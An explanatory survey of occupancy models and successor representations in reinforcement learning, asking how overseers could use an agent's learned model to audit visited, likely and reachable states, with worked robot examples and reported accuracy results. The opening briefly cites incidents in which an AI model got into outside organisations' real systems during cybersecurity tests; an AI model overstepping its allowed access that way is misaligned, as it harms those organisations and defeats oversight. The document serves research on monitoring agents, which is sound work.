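# Using an agent's learned model of the states it visits to audit where it has been and where it could go

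## What is a model of visited states, and what could an auditor ask it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent may steer a robot through a building, play a game or operate a computer. Some agents also learn a model that takes the present situation and a possible action, and generates examples of situations the agent is likely to reach later. Researchers developed these models to help agents plan and learn. In principle, the people who oversee an agent could also use its model to audit where it has been, what it has never encountered and where a given action could take it. Finding out where an agent has been already matters in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three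 incidents in which an AI model had got into the real systems of outside organisations.

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary at length. The terms come from a mathematical framework called the Markov decision process. A *state* is the model's description of the agent's situation at one moment; for a delivery robot, it might include position, speed and battery charge. In each state the agent chooses an *action* according to its *policy*, a rule that may be random. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. The environment determines the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

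The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) interprets γ as the probability that the process continues after each step; otherwise it ends. With γ = 0.9, the process lasts ten steps on average. This average, 1/(1−γ), is the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how far ahead a prediction with that discount factor extends.

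### The occupancy measure

The *occupancy measure* is the distribution over the agent's future states under a policy, with less weight on later steps:

d(s⁺ | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s at step t+1 is s⁺ | s, a), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here s is the present state, a is the action the agent takes now, before following its policy, and s⁺ is any state it might occupy later. P is the probability of being in s⁺ at one particular step. The powers of γ give later steps less weight, and the factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to one. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) describes the occupancy measure in terms of random stopping. If we stop the agent with probability 1−γ after every step, the occupancy measure gives the chance that it stops in each state.

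The idea goes back to the *successor representation* in Dayan's *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993). Dayan wanted a learning agent to treat two states as alike when similar states tend to follow them, and he illustrated the method on a navigation task. In its basic form, the successor representation is a table with one row for each state, and each row lists the expected discounted number of visits to every state. Multiplying the entries by 1−γ gives the occupancy measure.

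A table works for a maze with a few dozen squares, but not for a robot whose position varies continuously. For continuous spaces, mathematicians use the *successor measure*, which assigns mass to regions of the state space instead of counts to single states (*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Janner and colleagues trained a generative model of the normalised successor measure and named it the γ-model. A user can sample future states from it. Other papers use the terms "geometric horizon model" or "successor model". All of these are *occupancy models*, meaning learned generative models of the occupancy measure, conditioned on the current state and action.

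### A worked example

Take a robot in state A that can go left or right, and let γ be 0.9. *Left* leads to a safe bay B, where the robot stays. *Right* leads to a corridor C, and from there the robot goes on to B with probability 0.8 or to a flight of stairs D with probability 0.2. In either place it stays. After *left* the robot is in B at every later step, so B gets all the mass. After *right* the sum takes a little more work:

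| Step after choosing *right* | Weight | Chance of C | Chance of B | Chance of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| all later steps | 0.729 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Occupancy (weighted sum)** | 1.000 | **0.10** | **0.72** | **0.18** |

The stairs have an occupancy mass of 0.18 rather than 0.20 because the robot spends its first step in the corridor. The chance that it ever reaches them, called the hitting probability, is still 0.20. Occupancy mass combines the chance that the robot reaches a state with how soon it gets there and how long it stays.

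The figures also depend on γ: the corridor gets 1−γ, the bay 0.8γ and the stairs 0.2γ. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5, an effective horizon of two steps, reduces the stairs from 0.18 to 0.10 although the building has not changed. The counting convention matters too. The formula above starts counting at the state after the action. *BeJEPA* (2026), on a behaviour model for humanoid robots, also counts the present state, which at γ = 0.9 would give A itself 0.10 and the stairs 0.162. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the present state too but leaves out the factor 1−γ, so at the same γ the stairs would come to about 1.62 expected discounted visits over a long run. An auditor comparing figures from two systems has to check first which convention each one uses.

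The overseer can add up the masses over any *hazard set*, the states that the overseer has labelled dangerous. With only the stairs in the set, *right* scores 0.18. If the building's manager later puts the corridor off limits, the overseer adds C to the set and *right* scores 0.28. The model needs no new training for this, because the occupancy measure contains no reward and no list of hazards. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the successor representation adjusts at once to a change in what counts as good or bad, but not to a change in the transitions. Here too, if someone props open a second door from the corridor to the stairs, the stored predictions are wrong until the model learns them again.

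### What conditioning on the action adds

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at A to choose between *left* and *right*. A model that took only the state as input would average over the two actions and give B 0.86, C 0.05 and D, the stairs, 0.09. The 0.09 shows that A is slightly risky, but not which action carries the risk. A model that also takes the action as input gives the stairs 0 for *left* and 0.18 for *right*, so the overseer can compare the two before the robot moves.

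*Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) measures how much this matters, though for a model related to the occupancy model. The experiment ranked candidate plans by risk in two simulated control tasks, with seventeen plans for each starting state. It evaluated the rankings by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if two dangerous plans score 5 and 2 and three safe plans score 1, 1 and 3, then five of the six dangerous–safe pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 0.83.

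A predictor given only the present state had an AUROC of 0.500, because all seventeen plans share that state and so get the same score. Adding the planned actions as raw input raised AUROC to 0.547 in one task and 0.527 in the other. The predictor reached 0.791 in both tasks when it received the future states that a *world model* had forecast for each plan. (A world model predicts the next state, or a description of it, from the present state and action.) So the list of actions was of little use to this small predictor until another model had predicted where they would lead. An occupancy model also predicts consequences, but as one distribution over future states instead of a step-by-step forecast. The result is therefore encouraging for occupancy models, although the experiment did not test one.

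### Where it has been, where it is likely to go, where it could go

Three objects are easy to confuse here, and the robot example shows how much they can differ. Suppose that in training the robot left A a thousand times, 990 times by *left* and ten times by *right*, and that all ten right turns happened to end in the bay, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Suppose also that its policy is now always to go left.

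An auditor can learn where the agent has been from the distribution of the *training record*, which is the set of states, actions and next states used to train the agent or its model. The record here contains a lot of B, a little C and no D, so the auditor can conclude that the robot never stood on the stairs in any run the record includes.

The occupancy measure under the present policy shows where the agent is likely to go. From A, it puts all its weight on B. The measure changes when the policy does. In a small maze that Carvalho and colleagues use as an illustration, one square gets 0.16 expected discounted visits if the agent wanders at random and 0.66 if it takes the best route to the goal from the same starting point.

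The states the agent *could* visit are those it can reach under at least one policy, here B, C and D. A state belongs to this set however unlikely the agent is to visit it. Robotics engineers study such sets through reachability analysis. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes how they reason forward over a limited number of steps, using simulation, predictive models or worst-case assumptions, to determine whether an action could bring the system to states from which a violation becomes possible. In autonomous driving, engineers have also worked backwards from collisions to the states that can lead to one, and restricted the car's controls accordingly.

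An occupancy model for a single policy does not provide that set. Conditioning on an action only shows the future in which the robot departs from its policy once, by going right, and then returns to it. In the example, one departure is enough to include the stairs, provided that the model has learned about them. A model trained only on the ten lucky trips would give the stairs almost no probability.

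The training record does not necessarily describe the present agent, even though the same agent produced it. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove that even when a policy kept changing while it gathered the data, some single fixed policy would produce the same occupancy. But they stress that this occupancy is not that of the learning agent itself. For example, the robot's record matches a policy that goes right one time in a hundred, though the robot now never goes right.

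Their paper also shows that policies with the same occupancy measure can behave differently over time. In their smallest example, two policies have identical occupancy, but one repeats an action a fixed number of times before ending the run, while the other ends it at a random moment. Samples from an occupancy model also have no time stamp, as Janner and colleagues note. An auditor who needs the order or timing of visits therefore has to use the logs.

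An agent may be able to reach some states only by combining parts of different recorded runs. Suppose one group of runs started at A and stopped in the corridor, and another group started in the corridor and ended on the stairs. No recorded run goes from A to the stairs, but an agent could get there by following a run from the first group and then one from the second. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the separate policies that collected the data from their mixture, a single policy that chooses in each state as the collecting policies did on average. Averaging the separate policies' futures from A may give the stairs zero probability, even though the mixture can reach them. In a simulated maze, samples from the paper's occupancy model of the mixture included places that an agent could reach only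 by joining several of the short recorded runs. The paper used such samples as practice goals for a policy. An auditor could use them to look for dangerous states that no single run in the log connects with the present one, but this depends on a training method that joins runs, and not all of them do.

### Density, support and novelty

When states are continuous, asking whether the agent has been in a given state before is not useful, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same position. The usual substitute is to ask for the state's *density*, the probability the model assigns per unit of volume around that state. Unlike a probability, density can exceed one, and it depends on the units. Recording a floor position in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 10,000. An alarm threshold set for one system therefore can't be reused in another.

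An auditor can avoid this problem by stating density relative to a reference distribution, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* does for the successor measure. If the auditor used the training record as the reference and scaled the occupancy to sum to one, a value of 3 near some state would mean that the region's share of the agent's expected future occupancy is three times its share of the training record.

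The *support* is the region of states and actions where the training record has non-negligible density. The auditor has to judge what counts as non-negligible, so going right from A, which happened ten times in a thousand, could fall inside or outside the support.

A *novelty score* is a number that is meant to be higher the less a state or transition resembles the training record. The definition includes transitions because, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), "out of distribution" refers to an agent's interactions with its environment in reinforcement learning, whereas in other kinds of machine learning it refers to data. For example, if the robot rolled out of the bay and back into the corridor, both states would be familiar but the transition between them would be new. Novelty is also different from danger.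 A freshly painted bay may score high and be harmless, while a dangerous staircase should score low if the robot fell down it every week of its training.

### What makes the model the agent's own

An occupancy model is the agent's *own* if it learns from the agent's experience. It often also shares the agent's encoder, the part of the network that turns raw input such as camera images into a compact internal description. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (2018) gives an early example, in which the network learns its internal features together with successor predictions about them. In the method of Lawson and colleagues, the policy and the occupancy model can also use the same learned representation. The drawback for the auditor is that any information the encoder discards is missing from both the policy's input and the audit model.

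An outside monitor does not depend on the agent's encoder, and its designers can choose states that a human overseer understands. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor for agents based on language models, samples traces of an agent's behaviour and fits a Markov chain to them, which is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It aims to guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that the estimated probabilities are within a chosen error of the true ones. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) also learns Markov models for monitoring, and in its experiments they outperformed the alternatives, especially those without a model. The boundary between an outside monitor and the agent's own model is a little blurred, since a monitor that learns from an agent's traces is also learning from the agent's experience.

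Researchers have tested the parts of such an audit separately, but nobody appears to have published an end-to-end test of an agent's own occupancy model as an audit tool. For example, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares fifteen detectors of abnormal situations in six environments, which is relevant to detecting novelty but not to predicting where the agent will go next. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) comes closer. It uses the agent's built-in world model to generate imagined runs, then estimates the agent's occupancy measure from them. A safe policy should put little of that measure's mass on costly regions. However, the method uses the estimate to adapt the agent's behaviour during deployment, and no human overseer reads it.

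## How is such a model learned, and how accurate is it?

The simplest way to learn an occupancy model is to train it on future states from recorded runs. A researcher picks a state and action from a run, moves ahead a random number of steps, stopping with probability 1−γ after each one, and trains the model to generate the state found there. This works only if the runs are long and come from the policy the auditor is asking about. With data from another policy, the researcher has to reweight the samples, and Farebrother and colleagues point out that the estimates are then often very noisy. This method also never combines parts of different runs into one future. The main methods therefore learn from single steps, using an equation that relates the occupancy measure at one state to that at the next.

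### The recursion

Suppose again that we stop the agent with probability 1−γ after every step. It takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. With probability 1−γ it stops right there. With probability γ it carries on and chooses its next action a′ according to its policy. Where it will stop is then the same problem as before, with s′ and a′ in place of s and a. As an equation:

d(s⁺ | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(s⁺ | s, a) + γ E[ d(s⁺ | s′, a′) ]

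P(s⁺ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s⁺. E is the average over the possible next states and the actions the policy may then choose. We get the same equation from the infinite sum that defines the occupancy measure by splitting off the first term and factoring γ out of the rest.

In the robot example, this method gives the same figures as the long table of weighted steps. From the corridor, the robot goes to the bay with probability 0.8 or the stairs with probability 0.2 and stays there, so the occupancy from the corridor has those same probabilities. Going right from A puts a weight of 0.1 on the corridor itself and 0.9 on that distribution, which gives 0.10 for the corridor, 0.72 for the bay and 0.18 for the stairs.

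### One training step

No other distribution satisfies the equation at every state and action, so a model that satisfied it everywhere would be exact. Training moves the model towards that point one transition at a time. Janner and colleagues set out the procedure in 2020, and later methods kept its outline:

1. Draw a transition from the training record: a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
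2. Draw a next action a′ from the policy that the model is meant to describe.
3. With probability 1−γ, use the recorded s′ as the target. Otherwise, draw the target from the model's own prediction for s′ and a′.
4. Adjust the model so that, given s and a, it becomes more likely to generate the target.

At γ = 0.99, only one target in a hundred is a recorded state, and the other ninety-nine come from the model. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this *bootstrapping*. It can make training unstable, because every change to the model also changes its targets. The usual remedy is to draw these targets from a copy of the model whose parameters slowly follow the model's own.

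It can take many rounds of training before the model's predictions from the starting state fully reflect a hazard. Suppose the robot's model begins by predicting the bay for every state and action, and each round of training then applies the recursion exactly to all of them at once. After the first round, the model gives the stairs no mass when the robot goes right from A. After the second round it gives them 0.018, after the third 0.034, and it takes 29 rounds to come within 0.01 of the true 0.18. The remaining error shrinks by a factor of γ per round. Farebrother and colleagues prove a similar general result for their method, assuming each round minimises its loss exactly. With γ = 0.99, the guaranteed improvement is only 1% per round. So in this example, a model trained for too short a time underestimates the chance of reaching the stairs, and by more when the horizon is longer.

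The procedure needs only single transitions, which can come from a different policy than the one the model describes. It also combines information from different runs, so when s′ is the corridor, the prediction used in step 3 draws on everything that happened after the corridor in any run. One weakness is that in step 2 the policy may choose an action that was never recorded at s′, which leaves no data to correct the prediction.

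### From γ-models to one-step generators

The recursion can be used with different kinds of generative model, and most of the progress since 2020 has come from choosing better ones. Janner and colleagues first tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates states and a second learns to tell them from the targets. A GAN gives samples but no densities. They also tried a normalising flow, a chain of invertible transformations that turns random noise into states. It gives densities too, because one can calculate exactly how much each transformation stretches space. They trained the flow by matching log-densities directly, using a narrow bell curve around s′ in place of the next-state distribution. That target is exact only when each action has a single possible outcome, and gives a bound when outcomes are random, as in the robot's corridor. On a simulated pendulum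 and a two-link arm, the normalising flows were more reliable than the GANs, especially at high γ.

Tomar, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2024), in *Video Occupancy Models*, applied the recursion to camera images. They compressed each image into 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024 and trained a small GPT-style language model to generate the tokens of a future scene. The model takes only the current scene as input, not the action, so to compare actions they had to use a simulator to find what each candidate action would lead to and then query the model from there.

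*Flow matching* brought the largest gain in accuracy. A flow-matching model starts from a point of random noise, and a network supplies a velocity for that point. Following the velocities over an artificial time from 0 to 1, which has nothing to do with the agent's own steps, carries the noise to a finished sample. The 2025 method Temporal Difference Flows, or TD-Flows, builds the recursion into the training of the velocities. Its loss is

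L = (1 − γ) E‖v(x | s, a) − (s′ − x₀)‖² + γ E‖v(y | s, a) − v̄(y | s′, a′)‖²

Here v is the network's velocity and v̄ is the velocity of its delayed copy. The point x lies on the straight line from the noise x₀ to the recorded next state s′, so the first term trains the network to move toward s′. The point y lies on the path the delayed copy follows when it starts from s′ and a′, and the second term trains the network to match the copy's velocity there. A simpler variant draws a finished sample from the copy and trains the network to move toward it along a new straight line. Farebrother and colleagues show that this adds noise to the training signal in proportion to γ², and so does the most harm at long horizons.

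Their experiments agree with the theory. In a simulated maze, they trained models with effective horizons of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and checked how well samples from each model predicted the policy's total reward. The method with the loss above was about equally accurate at every horizon, while the alternatives got much worse as the horizon grew. At 100 steps, the method's error was almost four orders of magnitude lower than the simpler variant's. Earlier occupancy models had performed poorly beyond 20 to 50 steps.

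A second test compared the samples themselves with 2,048 true future states for each of 64 starting points, at an effective horizon of 100. It used the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. In the maze tasks TD-Flows scored 0.021, a GAN 0.203 and a variational autoencoder, another older type of generative model, 0.410. For a simulated two-legged walker the figures were 11.9, 24.5 and 111.7. The models were trained on data from an exploring policy but described other policies, so the results are also evidence that the procedure can predict the behaviour of a policy that did not collect the data.

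The samples get worse at longer range. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot with an effective horizon of 200 steps in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*. For one of the robot's policies, the error of a TD-Flows model, measured by earth mover's distance, rose from 4.40 in a medium maze to 5.12 in a large one and 7.29 in a giant one. Some samples passed through walls. The researchers added a loss term that makes long-horizon predictions agree with shorter ones chained together. This cut the error in the giant maze to 5.25, and fewer samples passed through walls. Such samples would give an auditor false alarms about hazards the robot cannot reach, and the model would also assign too little probability to the places where the robot does go.

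The improvement in accuracy raised the robot's planning success by only about 5% in relative terms. The researchers attribute the small gain to the planner's horizons of 50 to 100 steps, over which the original model was already good enough. Task performance is therefore weak evidence about long-range accuracy, but it is the main evidence available for the next two methods.

The first of them deals with data from many users. If couriers always send the robot left and cleaners always send it right, an ordinary occupancy model trained on both blends the two futures. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (Zheng, Park and colleagues, 2025) adds a hidden variable, the *intention*, which a second network infers from the recorded next state and action. The occupancy model then gives a separate forecast for each intention. The method takes the next action in step 2 of the training procedure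 from the record, so the model describes the people or policies that produced the data. On 36 tasks with numerical states and 4 with images, the method improved returns by a median of 1.8-fold over other pre-training methods. When the researchers plotted the inferred intentions for a task of moving a block, the picking and placing phases formed separate clusters.

Separate forecasts for each intention would help an audit, because an average over many harmless uses can hide a dangerous one. But nobody labels the intentions, so they must be inferred, and the evidence that they carry much information is mixed. *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting* (Uhrich, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) found that models that did not use intentions were competitive overall. In its tests, returns rose when a penalty that removes information from the inferred intention was made stronger.

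Uhrich and colleagues' own contribution, from October 2026, is a faster generator. A flow model needs several evaluations of its network for each sample (ten in their comparison), while a *drifting* model turns noise into a future state in one, shifting computation to training. During training, each generated state is attracted towards the targets, with weight 1−γ for the recorded next state and γ for samples from the delayed copy, and repelled from the model's other samples so that they don't all converge. Nearby points attract and repel more strongly than distant ones. Over sixteen simulated control tasks, replacing a flow model with a drifting model raised average returns by 14% but made training longer. Fast sampling would suit an auditor who needs many thousands of samples. However, Uhrich and colleagues measured returns and speed, and did not compare the samples with the true occupancy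 or compute densities.

### Compared with a step-by-step forecast

The obvious alternative is a world model that uses each of its predictions as the input for the next, so its errors compound. If every step has a 1% chance of a mistake that spoils the rest of the forecast, 63% of hundred-step forecasts contain at least one such mistake. The forecasts also have to be long. Janner and colleagues calculate that a one-step model needs 299 steps to cover 95% of the occupancy measure at γ = 0.99. An occupancy model samples from the same distribution in a single call.

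Error still accumulates, but during training, when the model learns from its own predictions. Janner and colleagues call this trade-off inescapable, but they also give a way to choose a point between the extremes. One can draw a future state from a model with a short horizon, draw again from there, and weight the successive samples so that together they follow the distribution for a longer horizon. To get from γ = 0.8 to γ = 0.9, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Five successive samples cover 95% of the distribution, while a one-step model would need 29. An auditor could extend the horizon this way without retraining the model.

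Direct comparisons favour the occupancy models, at least for control. Farebrother and colleagues (2026) trained a one-step model with the same architecture and training procedure as their occupancy models, and planning with the occupancy models did 201% better on long tasks. Tomar and colleagues, working with video, found that a one-step model predicted the distribution of returns less accurately than an occupancy model.

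The auditor loses information about the path, because a sample on the stairs does not show when the robot gets there or which way it goes. A step-by-step forecast at least shows intermediate states, so a reviewer could spot one inside a wall. A model trained for many values of γ, as in the 2026 planning work, could in principle be used to recover the timing. In the robot example, the stairs have mass 0.2γ. Dividing by 1−γ gives 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + 0.2γ³ + …, whose coefficients are the chances of being on the stairs at each step: 0 at the first and 0.2 at every later one. If the masses were estimated, small errors in them would cause large errors in the later coefficients, so this method could probably distinguish "soon" from "much later" but not identify the exact step of arrival.

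### Samples and densities

Most of these models are built to generate samples. An audit needs densities as well, because the two answer different questions.

To estimate how much of the robot's future lies in the hazard set, the auditor can draw states from the model and count how many fall inside. This works however irregular the set is, but small probabilities take many samples to estimate. If a hazard has probability 0.001, there is an 88% chance that 128 samples contain no case of it, and the auditor needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

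Densities are useful for judging a particular state. Suppose the robot is at some exact position, and the overseer wants to know how probable the model made that position a minute ago, or whether the forecast gives it more weight than the training record does. No sample will land exactly there. The overseer could count samples within some radius, but a small radius catches almost none and a large one mixes the state with its neighbours. With a model that provides densities, the overseer can evaluate the state directly, even if it is so improbable that no reasonable number of samples would include it. However, finding the total mass of a complicated hazard set from densities alone is laborious, because the overseer has to add them up over the whole region.

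Some model types give both, including normalising flows and the token model of Tomar and colleagues. In the token model, multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole scene. However, this is the probability of the compressed code, so the model gives no separate probability to a hazard too small to survive the compression.

A flow-matching model gives densities only indirectly. The auditor starts at the state in question and follows the velocities backwards to the noise it came from. The density of the noise at that point is known, so the auditor then works out how much the flow stretched or squeezed the space around the point along the way. If the flow doubles the volume of a small region around the point, the density there halves. The rate of stretching is the *divergence* of the velocity field, which is the sum of each velocity component's slope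 in its own direction. Computing it exactly in many dimensions takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it with random probes.

Training fits the velocities but not their slopes. A small ripple in the velocity field barely moves the finished samples, but its slope can be steep, and that adds error to the density. So a model may generate good samples and still give poor densities. Farebrother and colleagues reported densities for TD-Flows as the average log-likelihood of true future states, and their method beat its simpler variant in all four groups of tasks. But most of those states were ones the policy visits often.

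### Testing densities against the truth

Venugopal, Liu and colleagues tested densities directly in *Geometric Time Score Estimators* (October 2026). They built a problem simple enough that the true occupancy was known. An agent starts at one of five points in a plane and makes two small random moves. A coin toss then sends it in one of two opposite directions for the rest of the five-step run. Each method learned from 20,000 runs. The researchers then paired each of 50 possible future states with 300 combinations of present state and action, and compared the estimated densities with the true ones.

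Each method's score was its *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 if the estimates put all cases in the true order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. TD-Flows, contrastive reinforcement learning and temporal metric distillation (TMD) all reached 0.78. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell real future states from random ones, and TMD learns a distance that reflects how readily one state leads to another. A correlation of 0.78 isn't very good for a two-dimensional problem with five steps. If the estimates and the truth had a bell-shaped joint distribution, it would mean that about 79 of 100 randomly chosen pairs are in the right order.

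The paper's own method, called GTSE, learns densities from the start. It sets up a series of distributions p_k that begins with plain noise at k = 0 and ends with the occupancy measure at k = 1. In between, p_k describes a future state scaled by k with noise mixed in, and the noise fades as k grows. The network learns the *time score*, the rate at which the log-density at a given point changes as k increases. Adding up these changes gives the answer:

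log d(s⁺ | s, a) = log p₀(s⁺) + ∫₀¹ ∂/∂k log p_k(s⁺ | s, a) dk

The first term is the known log-density of the noise. Training follows the usual recursion, in which the network fits a time score calculated from the recorded next state with weight 1−γ, and the delayed copy's time score at s′ and a′ with weight γ. To get the density at a state, the user evaluates the network there for 20 or 30 values of k and takes the average, without a backward path or slopes. On the toy problem the method reached 0.96, which corresponds to about 91 of 100 pairs in the right order under the same assumption.

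The second test used 1,000 episodes of 501 steps each from a large simulated maze, in which a point-like agent took a new random direction every ten steps. To compute the true occupancy, the researchers divided the maze into cells, counted the recorded moves between cells and solved the recursion exactly for the resulting table. They then took 500 random pairs of a current state and a goal, with 16 candidate actions for each pair, and checked how well each method ranked the actions by the density they give to the goal. They reported results separately for goals nearer and farther than the median distance, and also let each method steer the agent towards five test goals.

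| Method | Toy problem | Maze, near goals | Maze, far goals | Test goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Flows | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Contrastive learning | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 3% |
| TMD | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0% |
| GTSE | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 38% |

TD-Flows did no better than chance in the maze. Venugopal and colleagues report that its training diverged because of errors in the bootstrapped targets, so the problem was not only in converting velocities to densities. Its inventors had more success. In 2025 they obtained accurate samples and good likelihoods in a point-mass maze at the same γ of 0.99, and in 2026 they trained working models in larger mazes at 0.995. They used a larger, more specialised network and modelled a trained policy, whereas Venugopal and colleagues gave every method the same plain four-layer network and modelled aimless wandering. In Venugopal and colleagues'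 robot tasks, TD-Flows did not collapse, and in one set it reached 35% of its goals. The results of 0.00 and 0.05 therefore show that training can fail completely under ordinary conditions, but not that flow models cannot represent a maze. Such a failure is worrying for an auditor because a model that has diverged still returns a number when queried for a density.

GTSE is the best evidence so far that accurate occupancy densities are possible, but its use for auditing is limited. It estimates densities but doesn't generate future states, so an audit would need a second model for samples, and the two models might disagree. Its density describes the policy that collected the data, which may differ from the agent's present policy. Rank correlation also doesn't measure scale. An estimator that made every density ten times too large would still score 1, but it would make any alarm with a fixed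 threshold unreliable.

The training targets become very large as k approaches 1, so the researchers stop the sum slightly early, and the result is the density of a blurred occupancy measure. They stopped at k = 0.9999 in the toy problem and the maze, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 0.014, and at 0.925 in several robot tasks, which leaves about 0.38. These figures are in the units of the model's state, where the starting noise has a standard deviation of 1. A blur of 0.38 could hide a narrow hazard next to a busy safe area.

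### Why errors on distant, rare states matter most

In the maze, TD-Flows failed on both near and distant goals. The other three methods differed far more on distant goals than on near ones. Contrastive learning fell from 0.56 on near goals to 0.14 on distant ones, TMD from 0.56 to 0.30, and GTSE only from 0.63 to 0.55. An auditor who tested these three only on near goals would not have seen how much weaker contrastive learning and TMD are than GTSE on distant ones.

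Hazards tend to be rare and distant, so their occupancy mass is small. They are rare because a competent agent seldom enters dangerous states, or its developers would have noticed, and distant because a warning is more useful the earlier it comes. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of entering a hazard 200 steps from now. At γ = 0.99, the hazard's occupancy mass is about 0.0014 if the robot then stays there. If the robot passes through for a single step, the mass is about 0.000014, and the auditor would need some 220,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The estimate for such a state also depends on many rounds of the model's own predictions, and each round can add an error.

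The usual accuracy measures change little when a model is wrong about rarely visited states. If a model moves 0.1% of the probability mass from a hazard to a harmless place one unit away, the earth mover's distance grows by at most 0.001, while the best score in the maze was 0.021. If it gives a region with true mass 0.001 a hundredth of the correct density, the average log-likelihood falls by about 0.005. A planner can tolerate errors of this size because it soon picks a new action and mostly needs the ranking of likely outcomes to be right. An auditor, however, may be using the model specifically to find that 0.1%.

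An evaluation for audits would have to test rare states separately and compare the predicted probabilities with how often the agent ends up in them. Of the tests above, the one with far goals in the maze comes closest. But its "true" occupancy came from the same recorded moves that trained the models, so it covers places the agent rarely reaches from a given state and leaves out places it never visited.

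## Can it recognise a state the agent has not met before?

An occupancy model describes the agent's future states, so it does not directly show whether the agent has met a state before. For the delivery robot, the model can leave out the corridor, where the robot has already been, and include the stairs, where it has not. To tell whether a state is new, the auditor needs a model of the states the agent has already visited.

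One way to get it is to average occupancy measures over the states where training runs began and the policies the robot followed, weighted by how often it used them. With *left* on 99% of trips and *right* on 1%, the bay gets 0.9972, the corridor 0.0010 and the stairs 0.0018. The stairs get more than the corridor because the average describes where the past policies were likely to lead, and the robot was lucky in where it actually went. The average also gives little weight to late steps. At γ = 0.99, step 500 of a run counts about 1/150 as much as the first.

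The simpler way is to fit a separate density model to the states in the training record, ignoring their order. This model gives the stairs a density near zero, which is what an auditor asking about the past would want. All the scores below use the record in this way.

### Scoring one state

Over the robot's thousand trips, the first position it recorded after leaving A was in the bay 990 times, in the corridor ten times and never on the stairs.

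**Low density.** If the bay covers 9 square metres and the corridor 5, their densities are 0.11 and 0.002 per square metre. A fitted model spreads a little probability everywhere, so it might give the stairs a density of 0.00001. The usual novelty score is minus the logarithm of the density, which is 2.2 for the bay, 6.2 for the corridor and 11.5 for the stairs. The auditor can set the alarm threshold so that only, say, 1% of held-out states from the record exceed it.

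**Pseudo-counts.** Counting visits works for a short list of states, but in a large space nearly every count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derive a count from how much a density model changes after one more visit. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to a state, and ρ′ the probability after it has trained on that state once more. If these probabilities came from counting, there would be a count N and a total n such that

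ρ = N / n  and  ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

Solving for N gives the *pseudo-count*:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For the corridor, ρ is 10/1000 and ρ′ is 11/1001, so the formula gives exactly 10. A neural density model also generalises between similar states. Suppose the stairs look like the corridor on camera, so the model gives them a ρ of 0.002 and, after one visit, a ρ′ of 0.0029. Their pseudo-count is then about 2.2, although the robot has never been there.

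Bellemare and colleagues tried the method on Freeway, a video game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the true count. But it was only a fraction of the true count, and it rose slightly while the chicken waited at the start, because the two scenes share features. An auditor can therefore use pseudo-counts to rank states, but not to count visits. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds the condition that the density model has to learn more slowly as its experience grows.

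Every row of a fully learned successor representation sums to 1/(1−γ). If all entries start at zero, a row's sum rises towards that limit as the agent visits that row's state, so a low sum indicates few visits. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* uses this to reward an agent for going to rarely visited states.

With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, one visit to the bay, where the robot stays, raises the sum of the bay's row to 0.1. Ten visits raise it to 0.96, a hundred to 6.3, and 990 almost to the limit of 10. The corridor's sum also depends on what follows it. If the ten right turns came last, when the bay's row was complete, the corridor's sum reaches 6.5 after only ten visits, while the bay's sum needed about 105 visits to get there.

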